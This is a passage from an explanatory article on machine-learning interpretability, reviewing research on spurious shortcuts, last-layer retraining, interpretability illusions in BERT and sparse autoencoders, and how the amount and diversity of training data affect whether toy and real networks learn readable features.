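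The workers assigned 1,000 of the pairs to the object and 160 to its surroundings. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one pair assigned to the surroundings. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five neurons responded to something other than the object.

To check these impressions on more images, Singla and Feizi collected, for each of the 160 neurons, the 65 images in the class that activated it most. Workers compared the top five with the bottom five, and for 152 neurons (95%) a majority said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. This is good evidence that people can read these shortcuts, but the 65 images are only the top 5% of one class, so the check doesn't show what the neurons respond to at lower activations or in other classes. In the original question, workers had to choose among three answers, none of which was "nothing recognisable", so the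 counts don't show how many neurons were unreadable.

The network was also unusual because it had trained on images altered to fool it, which earlier research had found makes a network's neurons easier to interpret. To test whether ordinary networks used the same surroundings, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions of each image. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of its pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on surroundings such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird such as its head lowered it by at most 4.6. The ordinary network therefore depended on the water, but the experiment doesn't show that it had a single neuron for water. The method can also miss cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender.

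### Patches and watermarks

Some shortcuts are marks that people added to the picture or the scene. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, cite a finding by Winkler and colleagues that a skin-cancer classifier with nearly 100% accuracy was sensitive to surgical markers, which are common in pictures of suspicious lesions. Le and colleagues studied a public collection of skin photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones do.

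Their network had neurons that clearly responded to the patches, but the effect on its predictions was less clear. If the network had treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, pasting patches onto malignant images should have lowered its accuracy on them, but accuracy was 64.4% without patches and 65.0% with them. On benign images, accuracy was 94.3% without patches and 100% with them. A neuron can thus respond to a recognizable shortcut that only modestly affects the network's predictions.

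Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give a clearer case of reliance on a watermark. They blended a handwritten digit into the top left corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Anyone who looked at a few training images would notice the digits. In all but 1 in 128 training images, the digit matched the class. They then tested the networks on images with random digits. Training with mostly matching digits rather than random ones raised the error rate from 4.3% to 25.3% for a ResNet-18 and from 7.2% to 52.4% for VGG-11, an older design.

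### Refitting the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the intended feature was missing or merely outweighed. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way, discarded its final layer, and froze the rest so its features could not change. Next, they ran a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background through the frozen network. They fitted a new final layer to the resulting activations by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts the label. A penalty on the size of the weights let the new layer drop features that did not help.

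Suppose there are only two features. One is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the other is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. If the original final layer gives them weights of 3 and 1, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced images, the background carries no information about the label, so the new layer gives it a weight near zero. The waterbird on land now gets a positive score. This works only if the frozen part of the network already contains a feature for the bird.

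On Waterbirds, the new final layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the groups' share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4% on that group but requires background labels for every training image. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Gains on two text datasets were smaller, at about 9 and 15 points.

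The balanced images worked much better when they came from data the network had not trained on, perhaps because of memorisation. A feature that stores one particular duck in a forest looks useful when the new layer is fitted to that same image, but it doesn't help with a new duck. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports, though, that refitting on the training data also helps if the penalty on the weights is heavy.

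### The part played by pretraining

The networks in these Waterbirds experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes classes of birds such as drakes, juncos and ostriches, so they probably had useful bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained copies of the pretrained network on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each copy on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

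| Training images | Birds on backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third row is the most surprising because that network was trained on no conflict examples, yet it recognised birds without the background about as well as the others did. This ability most likely came from pretraining, although the experiment did not test the same network without pretraining.

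The last row suggests that worst-group accuracy can be misleading as a measure of shortcuts. A network trained on Waterbirds images with only grey backgrounds could not have learned from them that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored about the same on ordinary images as the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. It may have learned the association from ImageNet, or unfamiliar backgrounds may have disrupted its bird features.

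To see what happens without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used collages like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. When the top half always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions.

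Refitting the last layer on balanced data was a better test of what else the networks had learned than covering the digit would have been, because an empty top half looks more like a 1 than a 0. The refitted layer was highly accurate on the 7s and 9s and on the clothing, which the networks' own predictions had ignored completely, but not on the cars and trucks. When the shortcut failed in 1% or 5% of training images, the refitted layer classified the bottom half, including the vehicles, almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

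Networks trained without pretraining lacked the intended feature when it was much harder to learn than the shortcut and the training data contained no examples where the two features predicted different labels. LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose proof covers a similar case, point out that last-layer refitting relies on the assumption that a network has learned both features, which still has no theoretical justification.

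### Neurons that mix the object and the shortcut

A new final layer can change the weight of each neuron but not what the neuron responds to. Le and colleagues repeated the method on the skin photographs and then looked at individual neurons. Refitting the final layer raised accuracy on malignant images without patches from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign ones without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%.

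The new layer gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons. Some of those responded to patches or the edge of the picture and hardly at all to the lesion. Among the neurons with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, as the researchers hoped. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone, but to the patch instead when there was one. The final layer can't remove such a neuron's response to the patch without dropping the whole neuron, unless another neuron's response to the patch cancels it out.

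These mixed neurons are also hard to interpret. A person who saw only images without patches would label one "lesion", and the label would fail on images with patches. But Le and colleagues show a few examples rather than a count, and they warn that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

The accuracy figures also suggest that refitting did not remove the patches' influence. With the new layer, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on those without, for both malignant cases (98.6% against 85.8%) and benign ones (95.8% against 77.7%). A network that ignored patches should show no such gap, unless the images with patches happen to be easier to classify. The gap may have arisen because the patches on malignant images were pasted in and those on benign images were real. The difference between real and pasted patches would then be a new shortcut in the balanced data.

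### Which layers are responsible

Refitting tests only the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov developed a method for measuring how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They trained some layers on clean data, where the shortcut does not predict the label, and the rest on skewed data, where it nearly always does. They trained all the layers at the same time and on the same number of images, so only the kind of data differed.

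Dividing a network into its last layer and everything before it gives four combinations. The table shows the error of a pretrained ResNet-18 on clean Waterbirds test images. The errors for the two mixed combinations follow from the shares Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| | Last layer trained on clean data | Last layer trained on skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers trained on clean data | 2.1% | 2.2% |
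| Earlier layers trained on skewed data | 7.4% | 18.2% |

Skewed data raises the error by 16.1 points in total. Training only the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds of this, in line with the results of refitting. Across three datasets and four pretrained network designs, it removed between 67% and 88% of the added error. But a last layer trained on skewed data does almost no harm when the earlier layers were trained on clean data. The last layer's weights can't fully explain the shortcut, because the earlier layers first have to make the background easy to use.

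Tsoy and Konstantinov call the earlier layers' part in this "encoding" the shortcut. They use "forgetting" the intended features to mean the performance still lost because of skewed earlier layers after the later layers train on clean data, which here was 5.3 points. They divided each network into six blocks and measured both quantities as they added blocks one at a time. Encoding happened mostly in the first five blocks, and forgetting was concentrated in the last two. Networks encoded the watermark digits relatively early and the link between gender and hair colour later, mainly in the fifth block.

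No single block accounted for the whole effect. In the ResNet-18 with watermarks, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 144%, while their contributions to forgetting added up to only about 11%. The layers evidently act together, so searching for a single layer that contains the shortcut is likely to be misleading.

The same experiments measure the effect of pretraining more directly. The next table compares ResNet-18 networks with and without pretraining. All figures are percentage points of error on clean test images, and "left over" means the increase in error that remains when the last layer trains on clean data.

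| Dataset | Increase, pretrained | Left over | Increase, no pretraining | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with watermarks | 21.0 | 5.0 | 41.4 | 10.8 |
| Waterbirds | 16.1 | 5.3 | 29.6 | 10.2 |
| CelebA | 13.5 | 2.7 | 15.1 | 1.6 |

On the first two datasets, the shortcut did about twice as much damage without pretraining, both in total and in the part that a clean last layer could not repair. A clean last layer could repair about the same share of the damage with or without pretraining. Even in networks trained only on the skewed data, most of the damage came from how the last layer weighted the features. Pretraining had no such benefit on CelebA.

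### Neurons that store the exceptions

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the neurons that memorise conflict examples in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each of the four groups, it ranks the network's channels by the size of the gradient of that group's loss, which measures how strongly small changes to a channel's weights would affect that loss. It then sets the top one, two or three channels to zero and measures accuracy on the training images again.

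Accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points on the two majority groups and by up to 11.96 points on the conflict examples. But the conflict groups are small. Among the 184 landbirds on water, for instance, a change of 11.96 points is 22 images.

Removing the channels left accuracy fairly stable on new conflict examples from the test set, as one would expect if the channels had stored details of particular training images. This helps to rule out the possibility that removal flipped fewer majority images only because they are easier for the network. If the channels simply mattered more for hard images, removing them should also have hurt accuracy on the new conflict examples.

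This network was far from memorising its whole training set. It correctly classified only 48% of the training images of landbirds on water and 70% of those of waterbirds on land, about 12 points more than on test images in each case. Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted every training image, so it would have had to store much more and might have used more channels to do so.

Researchers disagree about where networks keep such exceptions. According to *FairDropout* (2025), early studies placed memorisation mainly in the later layers, while more recent work found it at any depth. You et al. found the important channels spread over several of the earlier layers. Their training method, which discourages the network from depending on these channels, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.87 points. The method also changes the loss and gives more emphasis to difficult images, so the improvement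 is only indirect evidence about the channels.

They did not ask people to describe what the channels respond to. If a channel stores exceptions, the best description of it may be a list of photographs, as in the toy networks that Henighan and colleagues trained. Such a channel would be hard to interpret for a different reason than the mixed neurons in the skin classifier, and it would exist only because the shortcut did not work for some examples.

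### Having a feature and using it

When a network has learned the intended feature but relies more on a shortcut, narrow data has distorted how the network uses its features more than which features it has. Finding clear bird neurons in a bird classifier therefore doesn't show that its predictions depend on the bird.

The same gap appears in Chou and Hoang's transformers, a different kind of network. They looked for attention heads that supported the intended rule, requiring, among other things, that disabling the head lower accuracy on conflict examples as well as on the rest. Of 30 one-layer, two-head networks trained with 90% agreement, nine developed such a head at some point, but only one ever classified all the new conflict examples correctly.

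Retraining only a network's last layer is not always enough to restore the intended feature, even if the network was trained on all of ImageNet. When an object's shape and texture suggested different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified the picture by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4%, so most of the difference lay in the features themselves.

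Refitting also doesn't show that people can read the intended feature. Logistic regression can combine hundreds of neurons, and in Le and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, the new layer kept some 700, about a third of the total. Like a probe, refitting shows that information is present, but not that it is represented by any one neuron or any direction a person would recognise.

The strongest results also come from networks that did not learn their features from narrow data alone. A pretrained bird classifier is trained on more than a million varied photographs before it is trained on a few thousand birds. Hilton and colleagues' agents were not pretrained, so the ones trained on 100 levels may have lacked general features for coins and buzzsaws. If so, a new final layer could not have supplied them.

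## Can narrow data also mislead the person interpreting a neuron?

A network can have a clear feature for walls, and the person studying it may still label that feature "coin". People usually describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, so any gap in the inputs they search leaves a gap in the description. In CoinRun, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a neuron that detects coins and one that detects long walls will both have top examples showing a coin and a wall. Nobody could tell the two neurons apart from those pictures.

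Testing the label on new screens from the same game doesn't reveal the mistake, because "active when there is a coin" would correctly predict a wall detector's activations on every new level.

### Coins and walls

The same correlation makes it hard to work out how the network uses its features. In Hilton and colleagues' example, a value function rises by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, and any credits for the coin and the wall that add up to 2 would explain the rise. These combinations would give different results only on screens that the game never produces.

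| Credit for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

A researcher who found the −1 might conclude that the agent treats walls as bad, when the −1 only offsets the extra credit for the coin. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that this kind of correlation explained why some attributions had an unexpected sign. For example, their buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

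A sparse autoencoder can't separate the coin from the wall either. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The usual penalty on total activation strength even favours merging them. Suppose the network represents the coin and the wall as two directions of length 1 at right angles, each active at strength 1. An autoencoder that keeps them separate has a total strength of 2, while one that uses a single direction halfway between them gets exactly the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder would therefore learn a "coin and wall" feature even if the network stores the two separately.

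### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that people can give the same neuron completely different descriptions depending on the text they search. BERT is a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations that summarize the whole sentence.

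On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list suggested a simple description, but the three descriptions were unrelated.

To find out how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which are weighted combinations of all 768 neurons. For comparison, they drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two people looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

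| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network. A study that reports readable neurons should also report how readable random directions are.

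On average, people found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This average is rough because only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons could have had a set from all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to each collection occupying its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. So the Quora questions furthest along a direction are in a different region from the novel sentences furthest along it.

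Patterns appear in the first place because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common topic, even if that topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. To test this, the researchers compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when people had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than when they had not (0.010).

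Some of the patterns were probably imaginary, since one person reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56. Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in any one collection.

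BERT's varied training text did not prevent the illusion. People studied the same network each time and changed only the sentences they used to interpret it.

### Autoencoders depend on their own training text

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded while the network processes text. They choose this text separately from the network's training data, and their choice affects which features they find.

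*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares pairs of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early language model. A feature in one autoencoder counts as matched if the other has a feature with a similar enough direction. The table shows how many features matched when one aspect of the training changed.

| What differed between the autoencoders | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Text: short stories (TinyStories) or web text (RedPajama) | 6% |
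| Text: two broad collections (the Pile and RedPajama) | 29% |
| How many features could be active at once | 33% to 56% |
| Type of autoencoder | 43% to 60% |
| Random starting weights only | 55% to 83% |

The last row matters because autoencoders differ even when they train on the same text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of large autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features were shared. Without a comparison like this, a low match between two datasets is weak evidence that the data caused the difference. For GPT-2 small, changing the text lowered the match much more than changing the starting weights did.

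In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied one direction in a small chat model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They trained one autoencoder on conversations and another on the Pile, each with 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A single feature from the first autoencoder reconstructed the direction at least as well as 32 features from the second. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to include one for them. They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

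A feature can also seem to track a concept on one dataset but fail to on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found single autoencoder features that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy within each dataset but transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to use a wider range of inputs. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), autoencoders trained only on a chat assistant's replies had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages as on replies. Training on both reduced the error on users' messages by 53% to 63% without increasing it on replies.

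But more data doesn't always produce clearer features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, but automated descriptions did not consistently get better at predicting activations on new text.

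Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random. This improved the description scores in 79% of comparisons, although the language models were unchanged. It also made reconstruction worse, since the method favours unusually large activations over typical ones. For the diversity hypothesis, this means a readability score can rise because of the data used to measure it.

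Researchers can separate coins from walls by editing inputs to show the network one without the other. Another million ordinary CoinRun screens would not separate them. But someone has to suspect that the wall matters before making these edits. Edits can also change more than intended. For example, the levels with moved coins lacked the grey squares that showed the character's speed.

Synthetic inputs don't depend on an existing collection, but they may be unlike anything the network normally processes. Images generated from noise were useless for the CoinRun network. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead trained autoencoders on text that the language model itself had generated. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different starting weights shared 29% of their features when trained on this text, compared with 13% to 22% when trained on collections of instructions. But for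 five other models, the features were less consistent with generated text than with the Pile, and for four of the five they were also less consistent than with another web collection. The researchers concluded that web text was already diverse enough to cover what these models had learned.

Researchers can also test a description by intervening on the feature, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a feature whose top images showed pencils. When the researchers raised its activation in a model that writes about images, the model's love poem became a poem about pencils, even though the image was blank. But *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most of the autoencoder features it examined had no causal effect on the model's computation.

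An intervention still may not show what a feature represents. If removing a direction lowers the CoinRun agent's estimate at the end of the level, the direction matters, but it could represent the coin, the wall or both. Researchers also disagree about whether interventions can create illusions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that they can when researchers replace only part of a network's activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the paper's definition of an illusion would also reject reasonable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the researchers trained and evaluated their method.

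### Separating the network from the measuring set

Here, the measuring set means the inputs that people use to describe neurons. A study that describes each network's neurons using that network's own training data changes both the network and the measuring set. The invented figures below show, for two different explanations, the share of neurons that people can describe.

| Network's training data | Measuring set | If only training data matters | If only the measuring set matters |
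|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 40% | 40% |
| Narrow | Varied | 40% | 80% |
| Varied | Narrow | 80% | 40% |
| Varied | Varied | 80% | 80% |

A study that measured only the first and last combinations would find an increase from 40% to 80% under either explanation. It would also have to measure the middle two to show whether varied training data made the neurons more readable.

Kissane and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind by training autoencoders on activations from both the chat model and its base model, using conversations and the Pile for each. The text mattered more than the network in this case, since an autoencoder trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

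Comparing neurons across game-playing agents takes extra care because an agent's actions determine which screens it reaches. An agent trained on few CoinRun levels reaches fewer coins on new levels than one trained on many. Even if both play the same levels, people would be describing their neurons from different screens. Researchers can avoid this by recording one set of screens and running it through every network.

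A shared measuring set has its own drawback. The narrowly trained network's neurons may respond erratically to varied screens because they are unfamiliar, even if the neurons respond consistently on its training levels. Testing the network on both kinds of screen would show whether its features are unreadable everywhere or only outside its training distribution. If a study uses sparse autoencoders, the text they are trained on also needs to be held constant, and training them from several random starting points would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

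## In small models, does enough data produce features people can read?

Researchers who build an artificial dataset choose the quantities that generate it, so they know in advance which features a network should find. In some such experiments, networks trained on little data stored individual examples, while networks trained on more data learned general features. But those features did not always correspond to single neurons, and how readable the neurons were depended heavily on the network's design and training. One network trained on every possible input for its task still had neurons that researchers could not interpret.

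### When data reveals its own factors

Suppose a program draws a white square at a random position and size. The position and size are the factors behind the image. They are identifiable if someone could work them out from unlimited images alone, apart from a simple change such as a different scale.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general for a learner that has no labels and makes no assumptions about the factors. An example with two factors shows why. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define two mixtures of them:

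*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

*v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The mixtures *u* and *v* also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A program that chose *u* and *v* first, then calculated *z*₁ and *z*₂ from them, would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from the images which pair it started with. But a feature that follows *u* changes whenever either original factor changes, so it would be hard to describe in terms of position or size.

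The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for independent factors with any continuous distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data does not remove the ambiguity. Networks may still find the true factors in practice, because real images have structure that a suitable design can exploit, but something other than the images has to favour those factors.

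Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods meant to separate factors without labels. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using seven image collections, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each method. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and rebuilt it from them. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the networks that separated the factors well without knowing the true factors.

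In the two-factor example, both factors vary widely and independently, but that diversity is not enough by itself to identify them. Most networks in this field also have labels or rewards, which can supply some of the missing information. For example, if the label depends only on *z*₁, training favors separating *z*₁ from *z*₂.

### Variation that separates the factors

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of how to recover independent factors from complicated mixtures. Many of its positive results rely on an extra variable, such as the time or place of a recording, that changes how the factors are distributed.

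Suppose some of the images come from a second setting, in which *z*₁ has variance 4 and *z*₂ still has variance 1. The mixtures *u* and *v* are no longer independent there, because their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Someone who expects the true factors to be independent in both settings can now reject *u* and *v*. If the second setting had raised both variances to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero, and the wider range of images would not have helped rule out *u* and *v*, just as extra lakes do not help in Waterbirds.

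ICA researchers call this condition sufficient variability: the settings must differ in enough ways to rule out the wrong mixtures.

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this theory to agents that explore without any outside reward. The agent receives a random list of numbers, *z*, which the paper calls a skill. A network φ turns each observation into a list of features, and the agent's reward for moving from observation *o* to observation *o*′ is

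(φ(*o*′) − φ(*o*)) · *z*

The agent therefore receives the most reward when its features change in the direction of the skill. At the same time, training adjusts φ so that the change in features shows which skill the agent was following. Reizinger and colleagues call the behaviour diverse if an ideal observer could always infer the skill from two consecutive states.

They proved that diverse behaviour, together with several other conditions, leads to features of the form

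φ(*o*) = *As*

where *s* is the true state of the simulated world and *A* is a fixed matrix. The skills must point in enough different directions to span all the dimensions of the state, for instance, and training must reach the best possible solution. The theorem also requires the changes in state to be spread evenly over all directions.

The researchers tested this on simulated robots by fitting a linear map between the learned features and the true states. The fit was close when the network received the robot's state directly. When it received only pixels, the fit was somewhat looser for changes in the features. When the researchers replaced the unlimited supply of skills with small fixed sets for a robot called Ant, it explored less of its world and its features matched the true state less well.

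An agent that chooses every action at random may do many different things, but its behaviour is not diverse in this sense because its movements contain no information about the skill. Reizinger and colleagues proved that such an agent cannot earn the maximum reward. This may explain why methods that encourage randomness learn worse features.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the state only up to a linear transformation, so it doesn't guarantee that each factor has its own neuron. Suppose the state consists of a height *h* and a speed *r*, and two neurons compute 0.6*h* + 0.8*r* and 0.8*h* − 0.6*r*. A probe could recover the height perfectly by adding 0.6 times the first neuron to 0.8 times the second, but each neuron alone responds to both height and speed. The researchers could find the right combinations because the simulator supplied the true states. Someone studying a network trained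 on photographs doesn't have those states, and the theorem doesn't specify which directions to read.

### From stored examples to general features

Henighan and colleagues trained a toy network that stored its training examples as the corners of a polygon. They also increased the amount of data to see when general features would appear. Each of the data's 10,000 features was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active in each example.

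To measure how much of the network's two-dimensional space an example takes up, the researchers used

*D* = ‖*h*‖² / Σⱼ(*ĥ* · *h*ⱼ)²

where *h* is the point that represents the example, *ĥ* is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the examples. Ten examples arranged in a regular polygon get 0.2 dimensions each, and a hundred get 0.02. They calculated the same quantity for features.

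With up to several hundred examples, the network divided its space equally among the examples, and each feature had very little. With about 5,000 or more, five features formed a pentagon that took up most of the space, leaving little for the other 9,995 features. Between those sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern. As the number of examples grew, the error on new data rose for a while before it fell, which researchers call double descent.

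Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment for the same article, investigated what sets the threshold. He found that it moved when he changed how often each feature occurred. Networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, which takes about 10,000 examples if a feature appears once per thousand. Changing the penalty on large weights, which limits how many examples a network can store, did not move the threshold.

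The figure of ten is approximate. When Jermyn repeated the original experiment, he needed 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Networks with more than two dimensions also followed the rule less closely. The overall progression seems more dependable, because Marius Hobbhahn found a very similar one with a tenth as many features and less sparse data.

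A network can memorise a repeated example even when the dataset is large enough for it to learn general features. When Jermyn included one example five times among 30,000, the network stored it alongside four general features, where a fifth would normally have been.

These results support part of the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis, since the network did not learn general features from too few examples. But the five features in the pentagon are in superposition, so each of the network's two dimensions still mixes several of them, and the results don't support the idea that enough data makes neurons readable.

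### Modular arithmetic

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorise the answer for each pair of numbers or learn a method that works for all of them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had learned a general method and found one of the clearest examples of a readable circuit.

The network represents numbers as angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can do this calculation with waves, because

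cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and then choose the answer whose angle fits best. On a clock with 97 numbers, one wave is not precise enough. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. A wave that goes round 20 times as fast gives the neighbour only 0.27, although it gives some more distant numbers high scores. Adding several waves of different frequencies leaves the right answer as the clear winner.

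Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, note that networks trained on modular arithmetic develop neurons that each represent a different one of these waves. A person can describe such a neuron exactly and predict its activation for any new pair of numbers. Few people would guess the description from a list of the pairs that activate the neuron most, but the wave is obvious in a plot of its activations on a grid of all the pairs.

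Training time matters as well as data. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a two-layer transformer on half (4,656) of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97. In one run it memorised the training problems within 1,000 steps, solving at least 99% of them, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps. With no new data, it solved 99% of those too at about 79,000 steps. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Regular patterns had been forming in the neurons well before the accuracy rose, as Nanda and colleagues had also found for addition.

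Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why the amount of data also matters. Their theory assumes weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while the general method requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical dataset size, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. The argument resembles the one about description length, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

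The theory also predicts that a network which has learned the general method will return to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. They also found that networks trained on datasets near the critical size could end up generalising only partially.

Grokking can also happen without weight decay. Sheppard and colleagues trained eight networks without it, and all eight eventually solved the new problems, though the median time was 1.255 million steps, compared with 98,000 with it. The critical size also concerns accuracy on new problems, not whether people can read the solution. In modular arithmetic, the general solution happens to consist of waves that mathematicians already knew how to describe.

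### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether neurons would specialise when the data comes in distinct groups. Each input had 60 coordinates and belonged to one of 25 clusters. In cluster 7, for instance, coordinate 7 was near 1, the other 24 cluster coordinates were near 0, and the correct output depended only on coordinate 32, apart from a little noise. The output depended on a different coordinate in each cluster, and the last ten coordinates were always irrelevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and trained on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

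The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely at the two coordinates that matter for one cluster. For cluster *c*, the score is

*S* = √(*w*꜀² + *w*₂₅₊꜀²) / ‖*w*‖

where *w* is the neuron's list of weights. A specialised neuron scores at least 0.9 for some cluster, which means that at least 81% of its total squared weight is on those two coordinates. The second measure was monosemanticity, the opposite of polysemanticity. It is the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster, with all the clusters counted equally.

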